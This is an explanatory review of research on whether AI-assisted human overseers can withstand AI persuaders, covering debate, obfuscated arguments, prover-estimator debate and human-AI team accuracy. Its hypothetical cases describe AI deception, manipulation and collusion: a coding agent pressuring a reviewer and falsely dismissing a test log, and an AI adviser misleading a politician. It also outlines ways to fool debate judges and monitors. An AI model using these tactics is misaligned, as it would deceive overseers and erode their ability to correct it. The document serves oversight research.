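# Whether AI-assisted human overseers can keep pace with AI persuaders

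## What it would mean to keep pace with an AI persuader

An AI persuader is an AI system whose messages aim to move a person toward a given belief or decision, whether or not the belief is true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots now change people's minds in text conversations more than expert human persuaders do. Campaigners and fraudsters could use such a system, but persuasion is also a problem in the oversight of AI, where a person, the overseer, has to judge an AI's claims or work while the AI, or whoever directs it, is working toward a particular verdict. Researchers have proposed giving overseers aids, which are AI tools that help them judge, such as fact-checkers, critics, monitors that flag suspect messages during a conversation, and opposing AI debaters. An assisted overseer uses an aid and still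 makes the final decision.

Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten part of a bank's payment software and asks a reviewer to approve the change. The reviewer hesitates over one function. The agent immediately replies with several paragraphs, saying that the tests pass, the old code did the same thing, two other teams already rely on the new version, and waiting will hold up tomorrow's release. A second AI, which has been reading the conversation, sends the reviewer a private note that the tests never touch the function in question. The reviewer raises this, and the agent answers that the test log is out of date. The reviewer now has to decide which AI to believe. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a similar aid, a language model that reads the whole conversation except the other model's private reasoning and, after each turn, either advises the person privately or stays silent.

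The reviewer in this story has to resist influence during a conversation. A colleague who reads the transcript the next morning is auditing from outside. The colleague has time to run the tests, and the agent can't adapt its replies to the colleague's doubts, though an agent that expects an audit can write with the auditor in mind. If the reviewer has to convince a release manager that the agent is wrong while the agent argues its own case, the reviewer is arguing back. People could be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. The experts whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited competed with AI to move other people's opinions, which is closest to arguing back, so their defeat does not show that they would have approved bad code. The participants they tried to persuade were the ones resisting influence, but these were online survey-takers with no duty to reach a correct verdict.

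### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers use "persuasion" in at least two senses. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any attempt to shape a belief or action that the target could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The broader sense suits oversight better, because an AI persuader can combine rational persuasion and manipulation in a single message.

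Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. They treat deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as one form of manipulation.

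The line is hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists, among other tactics, making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. In the payment-software case, the persuader might remark that the reviewer hasn't worked with this framework for years. That remark could be manipulative, but it could also be true and relevant. The reviewer can't always tell whether they are being manipulated because, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out, manipulation often works covertly and is most dangerous when the target doesn't realise how it is shaping their judgement.

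Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process, where manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity to reason even if it doesn't persuade them, from harm in the outcome, where the person comes to believe or do something against their interest. For an overseer, the most important harmful outcome is a wrong verdict, and a persuader can cause one without any trick that a monitor would recognise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that this can happen even with truthful evidence, because a procedure can verify the right proposition while the framing steers how the overseer interprets it. An aid that checks only for lies and manipulative phrasing would miss this kind of steering.

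### Why oversight depends on human judgement

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

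The proposed solutions give much of the work to AI, but each still relies on human judgement somewhere. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators supervise other AI evaluators in a hierarchy that, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, also ultimately rests on human judgement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes such methods as amplifying the signal that human judgement supplies. If so, they can also amplify a distorted signal. A persuader that biases a person's verdicts also biases whatever developers train on those verdicts.

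The dependence is even clearer once a model is in use, when, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, oversight often comes down to one person who must accept or reject what a single model has told them. The paper analyzes two ways a check can go wrong. The check itself may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Persuasion can make the second error more common even when the check is sound. The reviewer above could have run the missing test but did not after the agent talked about deadlines.

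People may not notice when an AI persuader misleads them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers also warn that misaligned AI systems, those with objectives their developers did not intend, could use persuasion on the people who audit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight as a possible use of AI manipulation.

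Companies and lawmakers still rely on human oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not covertly work against their developers. One of its objections is that the company asserted the strength of its human oversight without demonstrating it, although AI can produce more output than people can realistically review and people scrutinise it less as they come to trust it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which means accepting a wrong answer when their own judgement, or a check, would have been right. This awareness may or may not reduce over-reliance.

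### Three tests

Whether an aid "works" involves at least three questions. Do human overseers judge better with the aid than without it? Does their accuracy with the aid hold up as persuaders grow stronger? Does keeping the human in the decision work better than leaving the check to the aid alone?

Improvement on the unaided human is augmentation. Synergy is more demanding: the human with AI has to do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. These are the definitions of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who reviewed experiments on human-AI teams. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts synergy formally. Let X be the correct answer, H the human's own answer, A the AI's own answer and F the final answer after the two have interacted. Synergy requires

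Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

The left-hand inequality by itself is augmentation. In oversight, A stands for the aid, never for the persuader.

Neither definition mentions an adversary or change over time, so oversight also needs a test of whether it keeps pace. An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Reviewers judge a set of code changes, half of them faulty, so guessing would get 50% right. An older AI agent argues for approving every change, and then a newer, more persuasive agent does the same. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

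| | Reviewer alone | Aid alone | Reviewer with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older persuader | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Newer persuader | 55% | 84% | 70% |

The aid adds 15 percentage points to the reviewer's accuracy in both rows, so the team passes the augmentation test in each. The team does not keep pace, because its accuracy drops from 80% to 70% against the newer persuader. It also fails the synergy test, since the aid alone is more accurate in each row. Against the newer persuader, giving the reviewer the final say lowers accuracy by 14 points. A study that reported only the gain over unaided reviewers would show a steady benefit and omit the drop in the team's accuracy.

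Keeping pace also requires accuracy high enough to be useful, since accuracy can stay constant across agents and still be poor. A reviewer who rejects every change, for example, can't be persuaded but scores only 50% against any agent. How high accuracy needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that showed augmentation without synergy. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. The same experimental design showed synergy on bird photographs, where people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%.

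A team without synergy may still have good reason to keep its human. Vaccaro and colleagues say that augmentation can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values. Oversight is often such a case. The invented 84% also assumes an honest aid, and the external review of DeepMind's argument warns of circularity when AI systems help build the monitors that later oversee AI. The synergy test is still worth running because it shows how much accuracy is lost by giving the human the final say.

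### How studies measure the effects

Persuasion experiments mostly report a shift in percentage points (pp). Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, had people rate their agreement with a policy on scales from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They compared the later ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, adjusting for people's initial ratings. The control chat matters because people's answers may drift just from taking part or answering the same question twice. Simon likens a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

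A shift in an overseer's view isn't necessarily an error, since an overseer who moves ten points toward a true claim is doing the job properly. Trials with a known right answer can report accuracy instead of shift. In those trials, a percentage point is the difference between two percentages, like the 15 points in the table.

Studies of human-AI teams measure all sorts of things, from error rates to completion times, so reviewers who combine them need a common unit. The usual one is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, that is, relative to how widely individuals vary. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the calculation for two separate groups:

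d = (M₁ − M₂) / S

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group averages, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and S is the pooled standard deviation, √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]. The factor after d corrects for the fact that d tends to be too large in small samples. Suppose 20 reviewers with the aid judge an average of 14 out of 20 changes correctly, and 20 reviewers without it average 11, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Then d is 0.75 and g is about 0.74.

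By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that a small effect on something like suicide rates can matter a great deal. Another problem for oversight is that an augmentation effect can stay constant while accuracy falls. The averages of 14 and 11 match the table's newer persuader. The averages for the older one are 16 and 13, which give exactly the same g when the spread is the same.

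*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an updated review restricted to generative AI, computes the effect size g against the human alone to measure augmentation, and against the better of the human and the AI to measure synergy. It flips the sign for measures such as error rate, where lower is better, so a positive g always favours the combination. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI working alone, so for the rest nobody can tell whether the human's involvement helped or hurt.

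For contests there is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It gives each player a number and turns the difference between two players into an expected score, the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply it to games between an AI overseer and an AI that tries to get past it. With O for the overseer's rating and P for its opponent's,

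expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((P − O) / 400)).

Under Elo, an overseer rated equal to its opponent can expect to win 50% of games, one rated 200 points lower 24%, and one rated 400 points lower 9%. Engels and colleagues give each model separate ratings for the two roles and measure how steeply each rises with general capability, which comes close to measuring directly whether oversight keeps pace. An unaided person's rating presumably doesn't change when a developer releases a stronger model, so if persuaders gain 200 points, AI assistance has to raise the person's rating by another 200 to keep the odds the same. However, the overseers in these games were all AI systems, and Elo ratings compare only players from the same pool, so the results don't provide a rating for a human overseer.

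### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

Evidence about overseers is direct when people face an AI persuader, as in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues and the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. In the nine studies, some of the 10,101 participants talked with a model that was pursuing a covert goal, and others read information cards. Trials that give people a monitor during such a conversation, or ask them to judge a debate between AIs, also test AI assistance.

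Computer-assisted chess, AI-assisted forecasting and decision support in medicine offer evidence by analogy. In these settings people also have to decide when to trust an AI, but the AI isn't trying to persuade them. A diagnostic system that misreads a scan doesn't generate arguments for its mistake or tailor them to the doctor's doubts. Games with AI on both sides offer a different analogy, since they include an adversary but no human.

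Many of the direct studies measure political opinions, which can't be checked against a right answer, so they show that people changed their minds but not that they ended up wrong. Decision-support studies usually have a right answer, and some measure the person, the AI and the team separately, as the synergy test requires. Debate trials with human judges come closest to having both an adversary and a right answer.

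Failures in the analogous cases probably carry over to AI persuaders more readily than successes do. If doctors accept wrong answers from a system that isn't trying to convince them, there is little reason to expect them to do better against one that is. Success in chess is less informative because it may depend on the player's sense of when to trust the engine, which a persuader can try to influence.

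## Arguments over who has the advantage, persuader or checker

People who expect assisted overseers to keep pace often argue that finding a flaw in a case is easier than building one. An AI persuader defending a false claim has to make every part of its story fit, while a checker needs to find only one part that doesn't. In the payment-software example, a single fact about the tests put the approval in doubt.

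Defenders can also use AI as capable as the persuader, so the overseer never has to outwit it alone. Overseers control the setting, so they can slow the exchange down, record it and replay it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a kind of replay that works only on machines. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. An opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since. A debater that used a vague word early on and later defined it to suit its argument is likely to contradict its own copy.

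### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game based on the checker's supposed advantage. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both agents to win.

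"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a human judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to learn everything about both places. Each agent picks what it thinks is the other's weakest point, so a short exchange can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments.

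All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent trained to win will learn to be honest. They say that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical matter.

The one completed experiment involved no humans. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, couldn't see, and each revealed three pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In debates where the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. When the liar could change its answer, that fell to 74.4%. This gives some support for recording what a persuader says and holding it to that.

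### What the comparison with PSPACE proves

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with results from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems H can solve alone make up the class P. If an AI supplies an answer with evidence and H only checks it, H can handle the class NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice wins if

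∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, she can make an opening statement x₀ and then, whatever Bob replies (x₁), a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts her side. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

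Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when the true number is 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a half she got wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

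Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. This does not show that debate works with people. Bob has to know which half is wrong at every step, so he must be able to count the primes himself, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The designer can also choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a human overseer arrives with habits and opinions. Irving and colleagues call the comparison only an analogy. They worry, for instance, about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they like its conclusion.

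Later work has weakened the assumption about computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

### Studying manipulation in advance

Debate deals with one disputed question at a time. Another proposal, which AI safety researchers have discussed online, is to learn how AI manipulates people before it does so outside of training. Developers would train an AI to persuade people of both true and false claims. A second AI would compare the conversations and look for techniques that appear more often when the claim is false. It would have to describe each technique clearly enough that a person, given time, could recognise it in a transcript. People would check a random sample of the findings,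 and developers would train a small monitor to spot each technique. Developers would deploy only the monitors, never the trained manipulator, and would repeat the process for each new generation of AI.

However, random checks miss rare events. If a model manipulates people in 1% of its conversations, a careful review of 100 random ones has a 63% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 10%. A persuader that saved manipulation for the few decisions that mattered most could easily stay below 0.1%.

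A commenter objected that the research would produce a set of techniques that reliably work on people, which is just what criminals and autocrats want. Teaching the public to resist a technique requires revealing it, and anyone the training hasn't yet reached remains exposed. The commenter compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Monitors avoid some of this risk because they can flag a technique without anyone publishing a description of it. But anyone who can query a monitor can keep rewording a message until it passes.

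### Attention, trust and time

The first argument that the persuader has the advantage is that people don't read faster when a persuader increases its throughput (the amount of text and number of claims it delivers per unit of time). *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fundamental bottleneck" in which comparatively little human feedback is available to supervise increasingly complex models.

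They also show that, in principle, the judge needs to read very little. Suppose Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation of a million simple logical steps, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only the location of that step, which takes about 20 bits, and three more bits for Alice's result and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits for a computation of m steps. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads a bit, so it bounds how much the judge reads but not how often a person would get the final step wrong. Also, persuaders in ordinary conversation don't have to lay out their claims in numbered steps.

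An AI aid also has to be trustworthy. The reviewer in the payment-software story ended up wondering which of two AIs to believe, and adding a third AI to check the monitor would raise the same question. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, replies on the checker's side that the exchange should end with the person fully understanding why the answer is correct, and so deferring very little to any model.

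That reply has some force, because debate doesn't need either AI to be honest, but it does need them to be real opponents of about equal strength. Irving and colleagues accept that if one debater is too strong, it may tell lies that the other can't refute, and they suggest running the same model on both sides. But copies of one model may also find it easiest to cooperate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a second AI helps only if it wants to expose the first one's lie and can do so, and recommends keeping copies of a model from sharing a large memory. Irving and colleagues would instead let each debater read the other's internal activity, so that intentional lies are easy to discover. A developer has to choose between these approaches, and either way the overseer has to trust that the two AIs are competing. That may be easier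 to test than honesty, since developers can plant errors and see whether the opponent reports them.

*Powerful misaligned AIs* also argues that people wrongly picture persuasion as something like a sales pitch. It gives the hypothetical example of a politician who has relied on an AI adviser for some time. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely suggests that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician, and the claim looks just like its earlier warnings that turned out to be right. Over the next month, a think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents support the claim, and AI helped shape both. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

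If influence works like this, the politician never calls for a debate, because nothing seems to be in dispute. Checking everything has a drawback too, since people who trust capable AIs will move faster than people who don't. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* contains a formal result relevant to gradual influence. A debater can bias each of its reports too little to affect the verdict, yet the information the reports convey about an unrelated matter can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result measures information in the transcript, not whether a reader's beliefs would change.

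The politician's story is a deliberately pessimistic scenario. It assumes an AI that is trying hard to deceive, other AIs that may collude with it, and no countermeasures. In it, people come to believe only slightly crazy things, not that 1 + 1 = 3. Researchers still disagree about whether AI persuasion works at scale outside experiments. Months of advice also leave a long record, which an auditor can search for patterns the politician had no reason to look for.

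### Obfuscated arguments

Even an attentive judge with help from a capable, honest debater can be unable to tell who is right. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

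Factoring gives a clear example. Two debaters argue over whether an enormous number is prime. It is the product of two different primes, like the numbers used in encryption. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime anyway. She says that if it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of her ten claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge the false one, but he can't identify it without factoring the number. He guesses, and she divides the part he chose into ten more. By the time the parts are short enough for the judge to check, the original range contains far too many of them to search, and only one contains a factor.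 He almost certainly ends up challenging a true claim, so she wins.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. But they also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second claim is false; if A is false, only the first is. Each claim can be split again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

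When a long argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, the honest debater can say only that any given claim has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Spot checks rarely help the judge tell the two apart, because they almost never find the flaw. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments and believe liars, or distrust them and reject true conclusions. Questioning a saved copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

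The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument spelled out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE had been too optimistic. They think that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those whose whole argument is short enough to write out and check.

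### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's job. Their protocol runs as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
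4. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and a person judges the last subclaim directly.

Bob makes an error when his probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next or disagree with the person at the end. Alice scores if she correctly identifies the direction of the error, and she scores more for bigger errors and in later rounds.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, he is off by only 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by lying. In code review, Bob could call a tangled function doubtful without finding the bug. Alice would then have to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts each test a little.

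The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim is judged wrongly. An argument is ρ-stable if

Pr(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is then 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. In a proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step allows up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion. Without stability, Bob can beat a truthful prover by spreading a large lie over many subclaims, with only a small error in each. False arguments still lose, so the protocol errs by rejecting true arguments. That is safer for an overseer than accepting false ones, but it could mean turning down a lot of good work.

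The proof also assumes that Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each verdict. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy that needs about as much computation as Alice's, but constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way. The computation Bob needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per step. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem. Three coauthors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their corrected proof.

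Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, add that stable arguments exist whenever a truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but that the judge then needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. A patient persuader could fake that independence. In the politician's story, the report and the emails look like separate sources, but both trace back to AI. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said it doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation. Irving agreed that the protocol fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, since the prover could then steer toward arguments the estimator can't handle. This is a serious gap for oversight, because the persuader an overseer most needs help with may well be stronger than any aid the overseer trusts.

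### What evidence would count against these claims

The theorems hold whenever their assumptions do, so experiments can't refute them but can show whether people and models meet those assumptions. For example, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetoric designed to exploit judges' biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it. This is some evidence against the central claim of debate, though honest debaters can use the same rhetoric. As a simpler warning sign, Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, which would mean the method isn't working.

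| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Refuting a lie is easier than telling one | Judges pick false answers more often as both debaters grow stronger |
| Human attention limits oversight | Overseers stay accurate when throughput rises and their reading time doesn't |
| Opposing AIs will expose each other's lies | Models let an opponent's planted falsehoods pass |
| Months of good advice lower people's guard | Long-time users catch planted errors as often as new users do |
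| Liars can hide flaws in most subjects | Skilled debaters can't build obfuscated arguments outside physics, or honest experts reliably find the flaw |
| Most truths have a stable argument behind them | Experts who know an answer often can't support it with independent evidence |
| Studying manipulation helps defenders more than attackers | Persuaders who learn the techniques gain more than trained overseers do |

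## When a human and a machine together can beat either alone

An aid that catches a persuader's lie does no good if the overseer sides with the persuader anyway. An aid can also do harm by talking the overseer out of a correct judgment. Simple arithmetic shows how often these two failures can happen before letting the aid decide alone would be better.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a code change is safe. The overseer reaches a verdict, sees the aid's verdict and then makes the final decision. If both are right, assume that the overseer keeps the answer they share. If both are wrong, the final decision is wrong too. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the outcome depends on which one the overseer believes. So

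team accuracy = P(both right) + a × P(only the aid right) + b × P(only the human right),

where a is the chance that the human sides with the aid when only the aid is right, and b is the chance that the human holds firm when only the human is right.

Suppose the human is right 70% of the time and the aid 90%, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken. The four cases are:

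| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 63% | 7% |
| **Human wrong** | 27% | 3% |

Suppose the human alone is right 70% of the time and the AI aid alone 90%. Both are right in 63% of cases, only the aid in 27%, and only the human in 7%. An overseer who always believed the right party would score 97%. If the overseer instead sides with the aid in 80% of the cases where only the aid is right, and keeps their own answer in 50% of the cases where only they are right, the team scores 63 + 21.6 + 3.5 = 88.1%. That is 18 points better than the human alone but slightly worse than the aid alone. With the second rate still at 50%, the first has to be above about 87% for the team to beat the aid.

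The team beats the aid only if the human's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones:

b × P(only the human right) > (1 − a) × P(only the aid right).

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the aid is more accurate than the human and the human always keeps an answer they both gave. The condition is hard to meet here because the human has almost four chances to override the aid wrongly for every chance to override it correctly.

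The paper also gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of them, and the team didn't beat the AI in any of those four. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, corrected the AI 202 times but rejected it 238 times when it alone was right, so a was 0.16 and b was 0.91. In all four studies, clinicians kept at least 84% of the correct answers that the AI had missed but accepted at most 41% of the AI's corrections. They seem to have trusted themselves too much, whereas the paper describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

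### As the aid improves

Suppose instead that the aid is right 99% of the time. Only the aid is right in 29.7% of cases, and only the human in 0.7%. Even if the human catches every mistake the aid makes (b = 1), a must be above about 0.976 for the pair to beat the aid alone. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the aid in one out of 40 of the cases where only the aid is right would do more harm than good. A perfect reviewer could add at most 0.7 points, down from 7 points with the weaker aid.

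In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a model in which people imperfectly combine an AI's advice with their own information. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best. How soon this happens depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has.

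However, the formula counts every mistake equally. If the 0.7% includes a hidden flaw that would let someone empty the bank's accounts, catching it could justify many needless delays. It may also be worth keeping a person as a safeguard in case someone has tampered with the aid.

### When a persuader joins in

A persuader can lower the team's accuracy without affecting the aid. In the earlier example, where the aid is right 90% of the time, if a persuader makes the overseer more reluctant to accept the aid's corrections, so that a falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the team's accuracy falls from 88.1% to 82.7%. The overseer still does better with the aid than without it, but would do even better by letting the aid decide.

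This calculation is probably too generous because it leaves the four cases unchanged. Ordinary mistakes have scattered causes, such as a tired reviewer or a gap in the aid's training. But a persuader can choose which falsehood to tell and how to word it, and it has a strong incentive to choose one that fools both the human and the aid. In the payment-software example, the reviewer and the monitor might both rely on the same test log, so an agent that falsified the log would mislead them both.

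The reviewer may then treat the monitor's agreement as new evidence. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect, which means treating sources as independent when they share information. In their model, this neglect can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's advice is informative. They also cite a result by Levy and colleagues (2022) that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs.

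Error correlation measures how far two parties' mistakes fall on the same questions. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and positive if they coincide more often than chance. If the human's error rate is h, the aid's is m and the correlation is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two AI checkers that accept the same false claim. If the human is wrong 30% of the time and the aid 10%, a correlation of 0.4 between their errors raises the share of cases where both are wrong from 3% to 8.5% and lowers the share where only the human is right from 7% to 1.5%. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.5, the team now scores about 86.5%, and a would have to exceed about 0.965 for the team to beat the aid. Neither party has become less accurate, so testing them separately would not reveal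 the problem.

### How much errors overlap in practice

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared committees of three people with Anthropic's model Sonnet on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of questions, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

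These figures are more encouraging than the invented example. Because people and the model were about equally accurate, an overseer with b at 0.5 would need an a of only about 0.59 to beat the model. Human and model errors were also less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two different models (0.60). This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, since a person is more likely than a second AI to notice what the first AI missed.

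However, people lost some of that advantage when they worked with the AI. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%). But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, and from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed plans that were unsafe. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the change. If it did, it moved the raters' errors toward the model's without any attempt to persuade them.

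Using several AIs may not restore the lost independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

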